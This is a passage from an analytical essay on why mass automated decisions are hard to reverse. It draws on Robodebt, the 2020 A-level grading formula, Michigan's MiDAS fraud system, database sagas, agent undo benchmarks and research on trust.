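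A decision that was made quickly can be slow to correct. The Dutch tax authority could calculate a repayment demand in seconds because, under its rule, a single missing proof of payment was enough. A fair decision needed the facts that the rule had ignored. Systems that decide quickly often do so by leaving out information that is expensive to collect, and when they do, the office has never had the records it needs to correct the decision.

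An organisation can avoid collecting the facts of each case if it is willing to pay some people more than they are owed. The Australian government did this with its Robodebt refunds, which were easy to calculate but also went to some people who had really been overpaid. Customs officials did not need to overpay anyone, since every importer who had paid the tariff was owed the money.

Reversing every decision works well when the error was taking money, because a tax office can afford to return a few thousand penalties that were justified. It is much harder when a model has wrongly approved some people to drive lorries or work with children. Withdrawing every approval would put honest drivers out of work, and leaving them all in place would be dangerous, so staff would have to look at each one.

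In the hypothetical benefits office, staff can return Dana's £2,400 by applying a rule, but someone has to ask her about the flat. It makes sense to ask before the tenancy ends, while her answer is still useful.

Even a small remainder of difficult cases can take up most of the time. If a program settles a share $s$ of the cases at almost no cost, and staff need as long as before for each of the others, the total work falls by a factor of at most

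$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

Settling 90% of the cases this way cuts the remaining work to a tenth. By 26 October CAPE had validated 83% of the tariff entries, which cuts it to about a sixth. Processing the remaining nine million or so entries by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 760,000 hours, or more than two years for 200 people. The agency may never need to do this, because many of these entries are probably no harder to calculate than the others and are waiting for a claim or a court ruling.

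The formula is optimistic if the remaining cases are the hard ones, as they usually are. Suppose a program corrects 95% of the hypothetical office's 52,000 wrong decisions. At half an hour each, the other 2,600 would take 200 caseworkers just over a day. If those claimants have lost homes or jobs and their cases take 40 hours each, the same staff would need 87 working days, longer than the 60-day correction window. A manager's report that the office has corrected 95% of the errors may therefore cover only the easy cases.

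### Letting AI systems collect the missing facts

The programs in these cases followed fixed rules, but a language model could write to all 52,000 claimants in their own languages, read the payslips they send back, and pass a case to a caseworker the same day if a letter mentions an eviction. It could also go through old files to reconstruct what a Dutch parent had paid for childcare. If this cut staff time per case from 40 hours to four, the same staff could reverse ten times as many decisions, and many classes of decisions that are collectively irreversible today might become reversible.

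This is the best reason to think that the problem will shrink as AI systems improve. But an office that can process a million replies a day still has to wait for them. A claimant who has moved house doesn't receive the letter, a former employer takes three weeks to answer, and a landlord may not answer at all. Most of the people contacted in the Robodebt trials never responded.

Somebody also has to judge what a loss was worth and whether an incomplete account is true. A model could propose an answer, but the person concerned has just been harmed by a model's mistake and may reasonably insist that a human decide. Offices that allow this should plan for the staff they will need.

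### Faults in the correcting system

A program that corrects millions of decisions also makes millions of decisions, so those can share an error too. Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'* reports that in August 2026 the customs agency postponed the next phase of CAPE to make sure that the program wouldn't wrongly change other duties that importers had paid. A shipment of steel parts, for example, may carry several duties under different laws, only one of which was invalid. If the program had removed valid duties as well, it would have created a second set of wrong decisions on the same entries, and the agency might have had to ask importers for the money back.

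The danger is greater when most of the original decisions were right. Suppose the benefits office runs a correction rule on all 2.6 million decisions. The rule fixes 90% of the 52,000 wrong ones, but it also wrongly changes 1% of the 2,548,000 right ones. The office then corrects 46,800 mistakes and makes 25,480 new ones, so more than a third of the changes are wrong. The rule is worth using only if the new mistakes do less harm than the ones it corrects.

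The office might well do less testing if the rule can only reinstate benefits and never cancel them. It would overpay some people, but nobody would lose their home as a result, as long as the office didn't demand the money back later. A rule that can change decisions in both directions needs much more testing.

Tests can also be faulty. CrowdStrike had a program that checked updates before release, but a bug in the checker let the faulty file pass. It is therefore safer to apply a tested correction to a few hundred cases first and have people examine the results, much as software companies release new versions in stages. CAPE's designers took similar precautions. They began with the simpler entries, gave staff a chance to review the recalculated duty, and had the program log its changes. Without the log, the agency would have to reconstruct the earlier entries if the correction turned out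 to be wrong.

The customs agency could take the time to test because an importer who gets a refund in October, with interest, loses much less from the delay than a tenant whose correction comes after her eviction. If the invented office spends 20 working days testing its correction rule, it will be too late to help 8,000 of the 24,000 people it could have helped at the start. Skipping the tests could harm even more people. The office would be in a much better position if it had written and tested the rule before switching on the model.

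## When later decisions are built on earlier ones

Even if the benefits office had had a tested correction rule ready when it found the fault in June, Dana's flat would still have a new tenant. Her landlord rented it to someone else in May because she had stopped paying, and the new tenant may have given up another flat to move in. Returning Dana to her home would now mean evicting someone who did nothing wrong.

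Correcting the error in Dana's file still takes ten minutes, as it did in February, but other people have since acted on the cancellation. This is *downstream reliance*. Undoing a decision that others have relied on also requires undoing or overriding what they did because of it. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s in systems simple enough to describe exactly.

### Cascading aborts, the domino effect and sagas

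A database groups related changes into *transactions*. A transaction either commits, which makes its changes permanent, or aborts, which removes them all. Suppose one transaction writes a wrong income into Dana's file. Before it commits, a second transaction reads that income and sets her benefit to zero, and a third reads the zero and closes her claim. If the first transaction aborts, the other two depend on an income that no longer exists, so the database must abort them as well, which is called a *cascading abort*.

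The database can't abort the second transaction if it has already committed. Designers therefore make each transaction wait to commit until every transaction whose changes it read has committed. Many databases are stricter and don't let a transaction read a change until the transaction that made it has committed. This prevents cascades, but any transaction that needs the data has to wait.

Programs that run separately and exchange messages may have no shared database to enforce such rules. Each program can save its state periodically and return to the last save if something goes wrong, but it may have exchanged messages since then. Randell (1975), in *System structure for software fault tolerance*, looked for ways to recover from software design mistakes as well as occasional hardware failures. He described how one program's return to an earlier state can force others to go back too, which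 he called the *domino effect*.

Suppose that programs A, B and C do the following:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | All three programs save their starting states |
| 9:05 | C sends a message to A |
| 9:10 | A saves its state |
| 9:15 | A sends a message to B |
| 9:20 | B saves its state |
| 9:25 | B sends a message to C |
| 9:30 | C saves its state |
| 9:35 | An operator finds a fault in A |

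If A goes back to 9:10 and the operator corrects the fault, A may send B a different message at 9:15, or none. B's save from 9:20 includes the old message, so B has to go back to 9:00. That cancels the message B sent at 9:25, which C's save includes, so C also has to go back to 9:00. That cancels the message C sent at 9:05, which A's save from 9:10 includes, so A has to go back to 9:00 too.

Each program has two saved states, so there are eight combinations. In seven of them, at least one program has received a message that no program has sent. The only consistent combination is the one from 9:00, so the programs lose everything they have done since. If the fault had been in C, the operator could have returned C to 9:30 without rolling back the others, because C had sent nothing after that.

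Randell proposed a remedy called a conversation. Programs that need to exchange messages first save their states together, and none may continue until all have passed a check. A benefits office can't make such an arrangement with 52,000 claimants and their landlords.

Waiting also becomes expensive when a task takes hours or days. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, pointed out that long transactions hold up the shorter ones that need the same data. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a *saga*, a series of smaller transactions that each commit immediately. For every step $T_i$, the programmer also writes a *compensating transaction* $C_i$ that cancels its effect. If the saga fails after step $j$, the system runs

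$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

For example, a travel program books a flight and a hotel and then finds no cars to hire. It cancels the hotel, then the flight. No other transaction has to abort, but the cancellations don't remove every effect of the bookings. Another traveller may have found the flight full and bought a train ticket, which she still has after the seat becomes free.

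### Undo for AI agents

*Revisable by Design* distinguishes between an AI agent's context (the text the model works from) and the changes the agent has made in the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the changes in the world. If the software restores only the context, the agent no longer has any record of an invoice it paid after that point and may pay it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, warns of such duplicate actions and of agents using a single-use permission again.

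An agent may make the same mistake without anyone restoring its context. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer, with and without a fault. In the faulty runs, the outside service carried out the request but its confirmation was lost. Agents completed 83.5% of the runs without a fault. When the researchers added the fault to the runs that agents had completed, the success rate was 46.7%. Agents that simply tried again performed an action twice in 53.3% of the faulty runs.

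The main experiment used two small models that anyone can download, so these rates may not apply to the best agents, although Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with commercial models. As a remedy, they tested idempotency keys, which label each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. The agents recovered every time and never duplicated an action when the service supported such keys, but only three of the 12 tasks involved such a service.

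Other researchers have adapted sagas to agents. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system that plans work for several agents and prepares a compensating action for each step. It stores each step's inputs and outputs and records which steps depend on which. When a workflow fails, the system uses this record to run the compensations in order. The record provides the information that A, B and C lacked, at least for steps inside the workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model for some of these operations, so the recovery can itself go wrong.

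According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), STRATUS, a system in which agents repair faults in cloud services, instead has an undo agent that keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses them if a measure of the fault's severity gets worse. Kang and colleagues object that people can inspect the recovery steps of such systems only after they have acted, and propose working out the steps beforehand.

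Reversing recent actions can also erase other people's work, as it did with the database table and the text files tested for *Can You Undo It?*. In a shared code project, an agent committed a change and then a human contributor committed another. The usual command for undoing the last commit removed the contributor's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that if several agents' actions are interleaved, compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

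*Always-On Agents* suggests linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If Dana's income turned out to be wrong, the office could then list the cancellation, the letter to her landlord and anything else its software had done based on that figure. The list would narrow the search for consequences, but it wouldn't show what the landlord did after reading the letter. Few systems come close to this. Of the 435 works the survey examined, only 27, about 6%, provided any way to roll back.

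### England's A-level grades in 2020

Students in England usually take A-level exams at about 18, and universities make most offers of places conditional on the grades. In 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. Schools instead submitted the grade they thought each student would have got in each subject, and ranked the students. Exam boards expected schools to be generous, so they adjusted the grades using a model they had developed with the regulator, Ofqual. The model was a fixed statistical formula and did not use machine learning.

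For each subject at each school, the formula started from the grades that earlier students there had achieved. It adjusted those grades if the 2020 group had done better or worse in previous exams than the earlier students. It then assigned the resulting grades to students in rank order. If a school's share came to two A grades in chemistry, the two highest-ranked students got them, even if the teachers had also proposed an A for the third. For very small groups, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. The Higher Education Policy Institute's *A-Levels 2020* (2020) reports that Ofqual had tested 12 approaches. Ofqual had refused to publish the model earlier because schools could then have calculated the grades themselves.

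Students received the results on 13 August. Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020) reports 718,000 entries in England. Of these, 27.6% received an A* or A, compared with 25.2% the year before. Teachers had proposed those grades for 37.7% of entries, or about 72,500 more.

Universities acted on the results immediately. On results day, Research Professional News reported that 30.2% of British 18-year-olds had a university place, up from 28.2% a year earlier, so the formula had not reduced the overall number. But students whose grades had fallen reported online that universities had withdrawn their offers. A student who had lost a place could accept another university's offer the same day, and the first could give her place to someone else.

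Officials had foreseen part of this problem. Six days before the results, Ofqual's head, Sally Collier, asked universities to hold places open until 7 September, where they could, for students they knew to be appealing (*Sally Collier letter to Directors of Admissions*, 2020). That would have given those students more time to get a grade corrected before losing their place. But *Ofqual removed appeals guidance for A level results hours after publishing it* (Research Professional News) explains that students had to rely on their schools to appeal for them.

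On 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula. Every student would get the teachers' grade, or the calculated grade if that was higher, according to *Student number controls* (2020), a government notice to universities. The exam boards already had both sets of grades, so they could apply this rule to all 718,000 entries without looking at any student's work. This undid the formula's reductions, but nobody can say whether students got the grades they would have earned, because there had been no exams.

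The same rule couldn't reassign the university places. UCAS, the admissions service, estimated that week that about 15,000 students whose first choice had rejected them now had the grades for their original offer, but some of the courses were full. The government promised all students with the required grades a place at their first-choice university and dropped its limits on how many students each university could take. *Information for students about GCSEs, AS and A levels and other qualifications* (2020) told students to phone their preferred university and keep trying if nobody answered.

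Universities dealt with the problem by enlarging courses where they could and, in some cases, asking students to start a year later, rather than by taking places back from students who had accepted them. Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978), in a survey of reliable computing, distinguish backward error recovery, which returns a system to an earlier state, from forward error recovery, which repairs the present state and continues from there. Restoring the grades was backward recovery, but universities handled admissions by forward recovery. A student who had to wait until 2021 got her grade back in days but lost a year, and she may have taken a place that a younger applicant would have had.

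### Why the law may protect a wrong decision

The government let students keep a calculated grade that was higher than the one their teachers had proposed. If it had restored the teachers' grades for everyone, some students would have lost places they had already accepted based on an official result. Reversing a wrong decision can be unfair to people who relied on it, and the law often recognises this.

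Section 48 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority withdraw an unlawful decision. If the decision granted somebody money, however, the authority may not withdraw it to the extent that the recipient trusted it and that trust deserves protection. The trust usually deserves protection if the recipient has spent the money or made arrangements that can't be undone without unreasonable hardship. It doesn't if the recipient obtained the money by deceit or knew that the decision was unlawful. The authority can generally withdraw decisions that granted other kinds of benefit, but must compensate the recipient for any loss caused by relying on them.

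English courts have reached similar results by other routes. Since 1991 they have recognised a defence called change of position. A person who receives money by mistake and changes her circumstances in good faith because of it may not have to repay all of it. In 1999 the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a home for severely disabled people, because it had promised Pamela Coughlan and the other residents that they could live there for as long as they chose. The authority could plausibly have spent the home's funding better elsewhere, but the residents had agreed to move there because of the promise.

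A decision can sometimes be reversed even when people have relied on it. British law allows the government to recover overpaid Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, even when officials caused the overpayment. Few people would want a hospital to keep employing a surgeon licensed by mistake, no matter how much he had borrowed to set up his practice. Someone has to weigh the harm of leaving the decision in place against the harm of reversing it.

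This weighing makes batch reversal harder. Suppose the office's model had wrongly granted 52,000 benefits instead of cancelling them, and the office had a complete list. A program could withdraw them all in an hour. But some families would have signed leases they could afford only with the benefit, and the office's records wouldn't show which. If the law protects those families, staff would have to ask everyone on the list. At half an hour a case, that would take the 200 caseworkers about 22 working days, and some answers would take much longer to check.

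Deadlines for reopening a decision similarly let people rely on it. The 90-day limit in American customs law kept many importers from getting their tariff refunds, but it normally lets importers treat a duty bill as final and set their prices accordingly. If officials could correct any mistake at any time, even their correct decisions would be less useful, because nobody could safely plan around them.

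### When the organisation can't take the work back

An organisation also relies on its own decision to delegate work to a model. It can become locked in to the model if it cuts the staff who did the work, or if it keeps them but they get out of practice.

Some evidence on lost practice comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics then used the system on some days and not on others. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the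 three months after it.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the system's help may become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

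But the study was observational, and other things changed between the two periods. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. The number rose mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

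With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the clinics had any AI. Lost skill could explain this if it outweighed the system's help. Or patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, although the fall in the detection rate without AI persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

A later trial in Norway didn't find a lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

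| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI system helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI.

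The evidence that doctors lose this skill is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence except the Polish study, which it treats as an early signal. But these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, with the AI assisting them. A caseworker whose office has handed over the rulings no longer makes any, and neither study can show how quickly she would get out of practice.

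If the caseworkers have left, the problem is clear without a study. The hypothetical office would need about 1,667 caseworkers to match the model's pace by hand, and it has 200. If it switched the model off, 17,600 people a day would get no decision, and nobody would be free to review the old cases. If hiring and training enough staff took 60 working days, more than a million claims would be waiting by then.

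If the office had not kept enough trained staff, a sensible director might well keep using the model despite its 400 wrong decisions a day. The damage would then continue even if the errors had been detected quickly.

### Reliance on human decisions

People relied on each other's decisions long before AI, and human mistakes also become hard to undo. A judge's error can put an innocent man in prison, and his employer will then give his job to someone else. In 2020 a human regulator chose the formula for the A-level grades. One could therefore object that people's reliance on earlier decisions is a reason to be careful with decisions in general, and has little to do with whether a model makes them.

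The objection holds for single decisions, but a shared error can leave many people needing the same kind of help at once, which scattered mistakes would rarely do. In an ordinary year, if an examiner marks one chemistry paper too low and corrects it a week later, the university can usually find one more seat in the laboratory. In 2020 about 15,000 students needed such a seat in the same week, many of them on the same popular courses.

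Speed can matter too. When Dana loses her benefit, her children may also lose free school meals, because some families qualify for the meals only through the benefit. If a school secretary has to read a letter and update a list, Dana may have a week to get the cancellation corrected before anyone acts on it. If the school's software reads the benefits database every night, the children may be off the list by morning. The software could put them back just as quickly, provided it also reads corrections and nobody has changed the list by hand in the meantime.

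Delaying each cancellation would allow more time to correct it and keep others from acting on it in the meantime, much as a database holds back a change until its transaction commits. A delay would be less useful to a student waiting for a grade in August whose course starts in September.

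## Harm that grows and trust that is lost

Dana lost her flat because her landlord found another tenant. Her position would have got worse even if he had kept it for her, because every month without the benefit added to the rent she owed and perhaps to the interest on money she had borrowed for food. How much worse a wrong decision gets with time depends on the kind of harm it does.

### Three ways harm can grow

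Some harms grow at a steady rate. If a claimant loses her free bus pass along with her benefit and pays £50 a month in fares, she is £100 out of pocket after two months and £400 after eight.

Other harms accelerate. Suppose a man borrows his £600 rent at the start of each month from a lender who charges 10% a month, and he repays nothing. After two months he owes £186 in interest on top of the rent he borrowed. After eight months he owes £2,748 in interest, because he takes out a new loan each month and the lender also charges interest on the unpaid interest.

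Harm can also come all at once when a delay crosses a threshold. A landlord may be patient with a tenant for three months and then evict her. If we put the cost of losing her home at £5,000, the same delays compare as follows.

| Delay before correction | Bus fares (steady) | Interest on rent (accelerating) | Lost home (threshold at three months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | £100 | £186 | £0 |
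| Four months | £200 | £663 | £5,000 |
| Eight months | £400 | £2,748 | £5,000 |

If the delay grows from two months to four, it costs the bus passenger another £100, the borrower £477 and the tenant £5,000. Another four months costs the borrower over £2,000 more, but by then the tenant has already lost their home.

An office with a backlog should therefore choose which cases to open first based on the kind of harm people are suffering. If the harms are steady and of similar size, the order doesn't affect the total. Borrowers who have waited longest should come first, because their debts are growing fastest. Among tenants, staff should start with those closest to eviction, even if others have waited longer. This is why taking the oldest files first restored nobody in the worked example.

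Thresholds are hard to see in totals. If 12,000 tenants have breaking points spread evenly over a year, 1,000 of them lose their homes each month. The total rises in a straight line on a manager's graph, just as the bus fares do, but a refund can repay the fares and can't make up for losing a home.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software searched the records of people who had claimed unemployment benefits for discrepancies, decided whether they had committed fraud, and collected the money by taking their tax refunds and part of their wages. The agency was short of money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024)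 reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In the year before the launch, the agency laid off 400 people, a third of its workforce, according to Bridge Magazine.

MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed chains of rules, to identify fraud, so it isn't evidence of how a learned model fails. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, available on FindLaw, the software sent a questionnaire to anyone it had flagged, then determined that the person had committed fraud if they didn't reply or chose certain answers. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, told Bridge Magazine that one form asked people why they had thought they were entitled to benefits, and that anyone who ticked "I needed the money" was counted as a fraudster.

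The software also made much the same mistake as Robodebt. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 in the part of a quarter before his layoff. According to a lawsuit, MiDAS spread this over all 13 weeks, so he seemed to have been working while he claimed benefits.

Many people didn't know they had been accused, because the agency posted the notices to online accounts. MiDAS searched claims from as far back as 2007, and people who had long since found work had no reason to check those accounts. If they didn't protest within 30 days, the finding became final and they owed the benefits, a penalty of four times that amount, and interest. A supposed overpayment of $3,000 became a debt of $15,000 before interest. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl describes a former client, a disabled veteran, who had collected $8,946 in benefits and got a bill for more than $50,000.

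Fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). That August, after 22 months, the agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions and assigned trained staff to review every case.

### How many findings were wrong

The most quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a first review of 22,427 cases, in which the agency decided that 20,965 were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The agency went on to review all 62,784 cases from those 22 months in which the claimant hadn't appealed, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives lower figures. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made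 alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the software had flagged for an investigator. Overall, about 70% of the findings were wrong. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had been settled on appeal.

Cases that involved an investigator had fewer errors, though some of the difference may come from the kinds of cases the software passed on. Even so, a 44% reversal rate is very high for decisions that involved a person.

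The agency also said most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. It had an interest in playing down its mistakes. But even if it was right, someone overpaid $3,000 through an honest mistake owed $3,000, not $15,000.

### Refunds, lawsuits and what they left out

The agency refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, an average of about $520 each. In December 2014 it had accused Grant Bauserman of owing $19,910. He sued on 9 September 2015, three weeks before the agency declared its findings against him void. The state argued that the claimants had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court decided that the deadline ran from the day the state first took each claimant's money, so Bauserman and Teddy Broe had sued in time but Karl Williams had not.

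In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, even after it has returned their money. The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million. Claim forms were due by 14 April 2023 (State of Michigan, 2023), and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the software stopped. The settlement covered about 3,200 people (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of about $6,250 each before legal fees. The state had collected money from these people, so the average doesn't show what all 40,000 had lost, but it does suggest how far a refund can fall short of covering people's losses.

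Four other claimants sued agency officials in federal court and lost in June 2023. The appeals court noted that the state had taken nothing from them until months or years after the fraud findings, and that they could have appealed in the meantime. That is a fair point in the officials' defence, but it also means the agency had a long time to clear these people at almost no cost. The right to appeal expired by law after 30 days, long before most people would have noticed money missing.

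Once collection began, the same finding could cause all three kinds of harm. Penalties and interest turned Nancy DeRocco's supposed overpayment of about $3,000 in 2012 into a debt of more than $14,000. The state took more than $2,000 from her tax refunds and then a quarter of each paycheque. The agency refused her request for a hardship waiver because her debt was "due to fraud". She filed for bankruptcy in October 2015. The court cut the debt to about $3,300 and ordered her to pay it off at $200 a month. Bridge Magazine reported that she might not get even that money back if the claimants won, because the payments could count as voluntary.

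Others were in a similar position. ABI's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies* explains that debts to the agency could survive a bankruptcy that wiped out most other debts, so people had a strong reason to settle even if they thought they owed nothing. Michigan House Democrats say the agency reported 1,100 bankruptcies among the people it had falsely accused. That is under 3% of them, and some might have gone bankrupt anyway, since all had been out of work at some time. Nobody has worked out how many bankruptcies the accusations caused.

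Robert Nevins, a Lansing city employee, won an order for the return of $6,000 but had paid $2,000 in legal fees. Kohl, who represented some of the claimants, writes that people lost their homes and that several still fail credit checks. The state had also prosecuted some of the people it accused, and dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017, according to Michigan Public (2017).

### Measuring the effects of a late payment

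Individual stories can't show how often a missed payment does lasting damage, because reporters look for people who suffered. Economists have studied other groups whose money came late or not at all for reasons outside their control.

A short delay in payment may do little harm if the money arrives in full. During the American government shutdown of October 2013, many federal employees received a paycheque about 40% smaller than usual and got the rest two weeks later. Gelman, Kariv and colleagues (2020), in *How Individuals Respond to a Liquidity Shock*, followed their bank and card accounts through a personal finance app and found that spending dropped sharply, then recovered. Many people got through the fortnight cheaply by putting off a mortgage or credit card payment. But they had steady jobs and, unlike someone accused of fraud, knew the money would probably come.

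The timing of a single payment can determine whether people close to eviction keep their homes. Chicago has a telephone line that offers emergency money for rent and bills, but some days it has none left. *The Impact of Homelessness Prevention Programs on Homelessness* (Evans, Sullivan and Wallskog, 2016) compared people who called when money was available with similar people who called when it wasn't, 4,448 in all. Those who called when money was available were 76% less likely to enter a homeless shelter. Only about 2% of the others entered one within six months, so most people managed without the money. In a class with 52,000 wrong decisions, though, 2% would be more than 1,000 people.

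Delay can also reduce what people earn years later. Americans who apply for disability benefits mostly stay out of work while they wait, since working could count against them. Some examiners are slower than others, and applicants are assigned to them more or less at random. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015) used these differences in speed to find that waiting about two months longer reduced long-run earnings by about 5%. The loss came from the wait rather than a wrong decision, so repaying benefits wouldn't have undone it.

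None of these researchers studied people harmed by a faulty automated system, who may also have to pay penalties or recover from an accusation. But together their results suggest that most people get through a short gap with little lasting loss, while a minority cross a threshold beyond which the loss lasts. An office that looks at the average claimant would underestimate the harm to that minority.

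### Why trust falls faster than it rises

In 2014, while MiDAS was wrongly flagging thousands of people for fraud, the agency boasted that the system was creating a "greater sense of service-level trust". Nevins told Bridge Magazine that the experience had eroded his trust in the state government. Just before his hearing, the agency had sent another fraud finding to his address, this time with a stranger's name on it.

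The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that people lose trust much more easily than they gain it. Failures are usually visible events, such as accidents or lies, while good performance mostly consists of nothing going wrong. People also give bad news more weight and tend to find its sources more credible. Distrust also persists because people who avoid an institution don't see it improve.

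Slovic asked 103 students how much each of 45 invented news items would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power station. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, had much more effect than good news, such as a year without problems. The only item that did much to raise trust was the creation of a board of local citizens with legal power to shut the plant down.

Most people in 1993 already had doubts about nuclear power, and may have given more weight to news that confirmed those doubts. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tested this in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, a survey of about 400 people in Britain on genetically modified food. Like Slovic, they found that bad news affected trust more than good news overall, but part of the difference depended on people's prior beliefs. An agency that people already like may therefore lose less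 trust after one failure than Slovic's results imply.

### Trust after a scandal

Failures by AI systems may damage trust more widely than failures by people. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung report 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, who read about a mistake in a public service such as the allocation of benefits. Reading about an AI system's mistake lowered participants' opinions of other AI systems more than reading about an official's mistake lowered their opinions of other officials. Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are. They measured opinions shortly after people read a story, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

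National surveys are harder to interpret. In the Australian government's yearly survey, about 61% of people said they trusted public services in both 2022 and 2023, when the Royal Commission published its findings on Robodebt, and about 58% said so in 2024. The inquiry doesn't seem to have caused a collapse in trust, but Australians had known about the scheme since early 2017, so any earlier loss would already be in the 2022 figure. In the Netherlands, the share of people who trusted parliament fell from about half in 2020 to about a quarter in 2022. The government resigned over the childcare benefits affair in between, but trust had been unusually high at the start of the pandemic, and by 2022 the Dutch had other complaints, including a record-long coalition negotiation.

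People's behavior may change less than their survey answers. In 2005, a Milwaukee newspaper reported that police officers had beaten a Black man named Frank Jude. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) estimated that the report led residents to make about 22,200 fewer emergency calls over the following year. Zoorob (2020) repeated the analysis in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* and found that the result depended on one unusual week at the end of the data. Without that week, there was no significant fall. Desmond and colleagues defended their conclusion. People who need the police in an emergency have no one else to call, and people who need benefits have no other office to go to, so a steady number of claims wouldn't prove that claimants trust the office.

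### Asking victims to come forward

Lost trust can make reversal harder, because the office often needs help from the people it has harmed. It needs Dana to open its letter, tell it about the flat and send bank statements. But its last letter cancelled her benefit for no good reason, and she may expect this one to do something similar.

With its complete list, the hypothetical office can correct 24,000 of the 52,000 wrong decisions in time. If it has to hear from each claimant before acting, and 40% reply in time, it can correct only 9,600, or 18% of the wrong decisions.

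About two thirds of the people eligible for the new Robodebt settlement didn't register, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to distrust. Some had moved, some were ill, and some probably thought the money wasn't worth the trouble. The Dutch government had treated parents as fraudsters, yet they came forward in large numbers, perhaps because it promised them €30,000.

Michigan's refunds reached nearly everyone. The agency reviewed every case that hadn't been appealed, so people didn't have to apply. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports that only about 500 people had not yet claimed their money. Distrust therefore hampers an office much less when it is returning money than when it has to ask people about a lost home or job.

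### Whether people should trust it less

Lost trust may not seem like a harm when an agency gets most of its fraud findings wrong, because people who trust it less have corrected a mistaken belief. Too much trust had also made things worse in Michigan. When Jason Doss, a Ford worker, found in March 2015 that the state was taking part of his wages, he thought, "There must be a mistake. They will fix it." Nearly two years later, the state had taken more than $14,000.

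The asymmetry that Slovic described can be reasonable. Suppose a claimant is 90% sure that her office is careful. A careful office wrongly accuses one claimant in 1,000 at each check, and a careless one wrongly accuses one in 20. If the office wrongly accuses her, she should divide her odds of 9 to 1 by 50, which leaves her only about 15% sure that it is careful. Each correct check afterwards should raise her odds by about 5%, so she needs 78 of them to be 90% sure again. At one check a month, that takes six and a half years. Her trust can recover this slowly without any bias against the office, because a careless office also gets most of its checks right.

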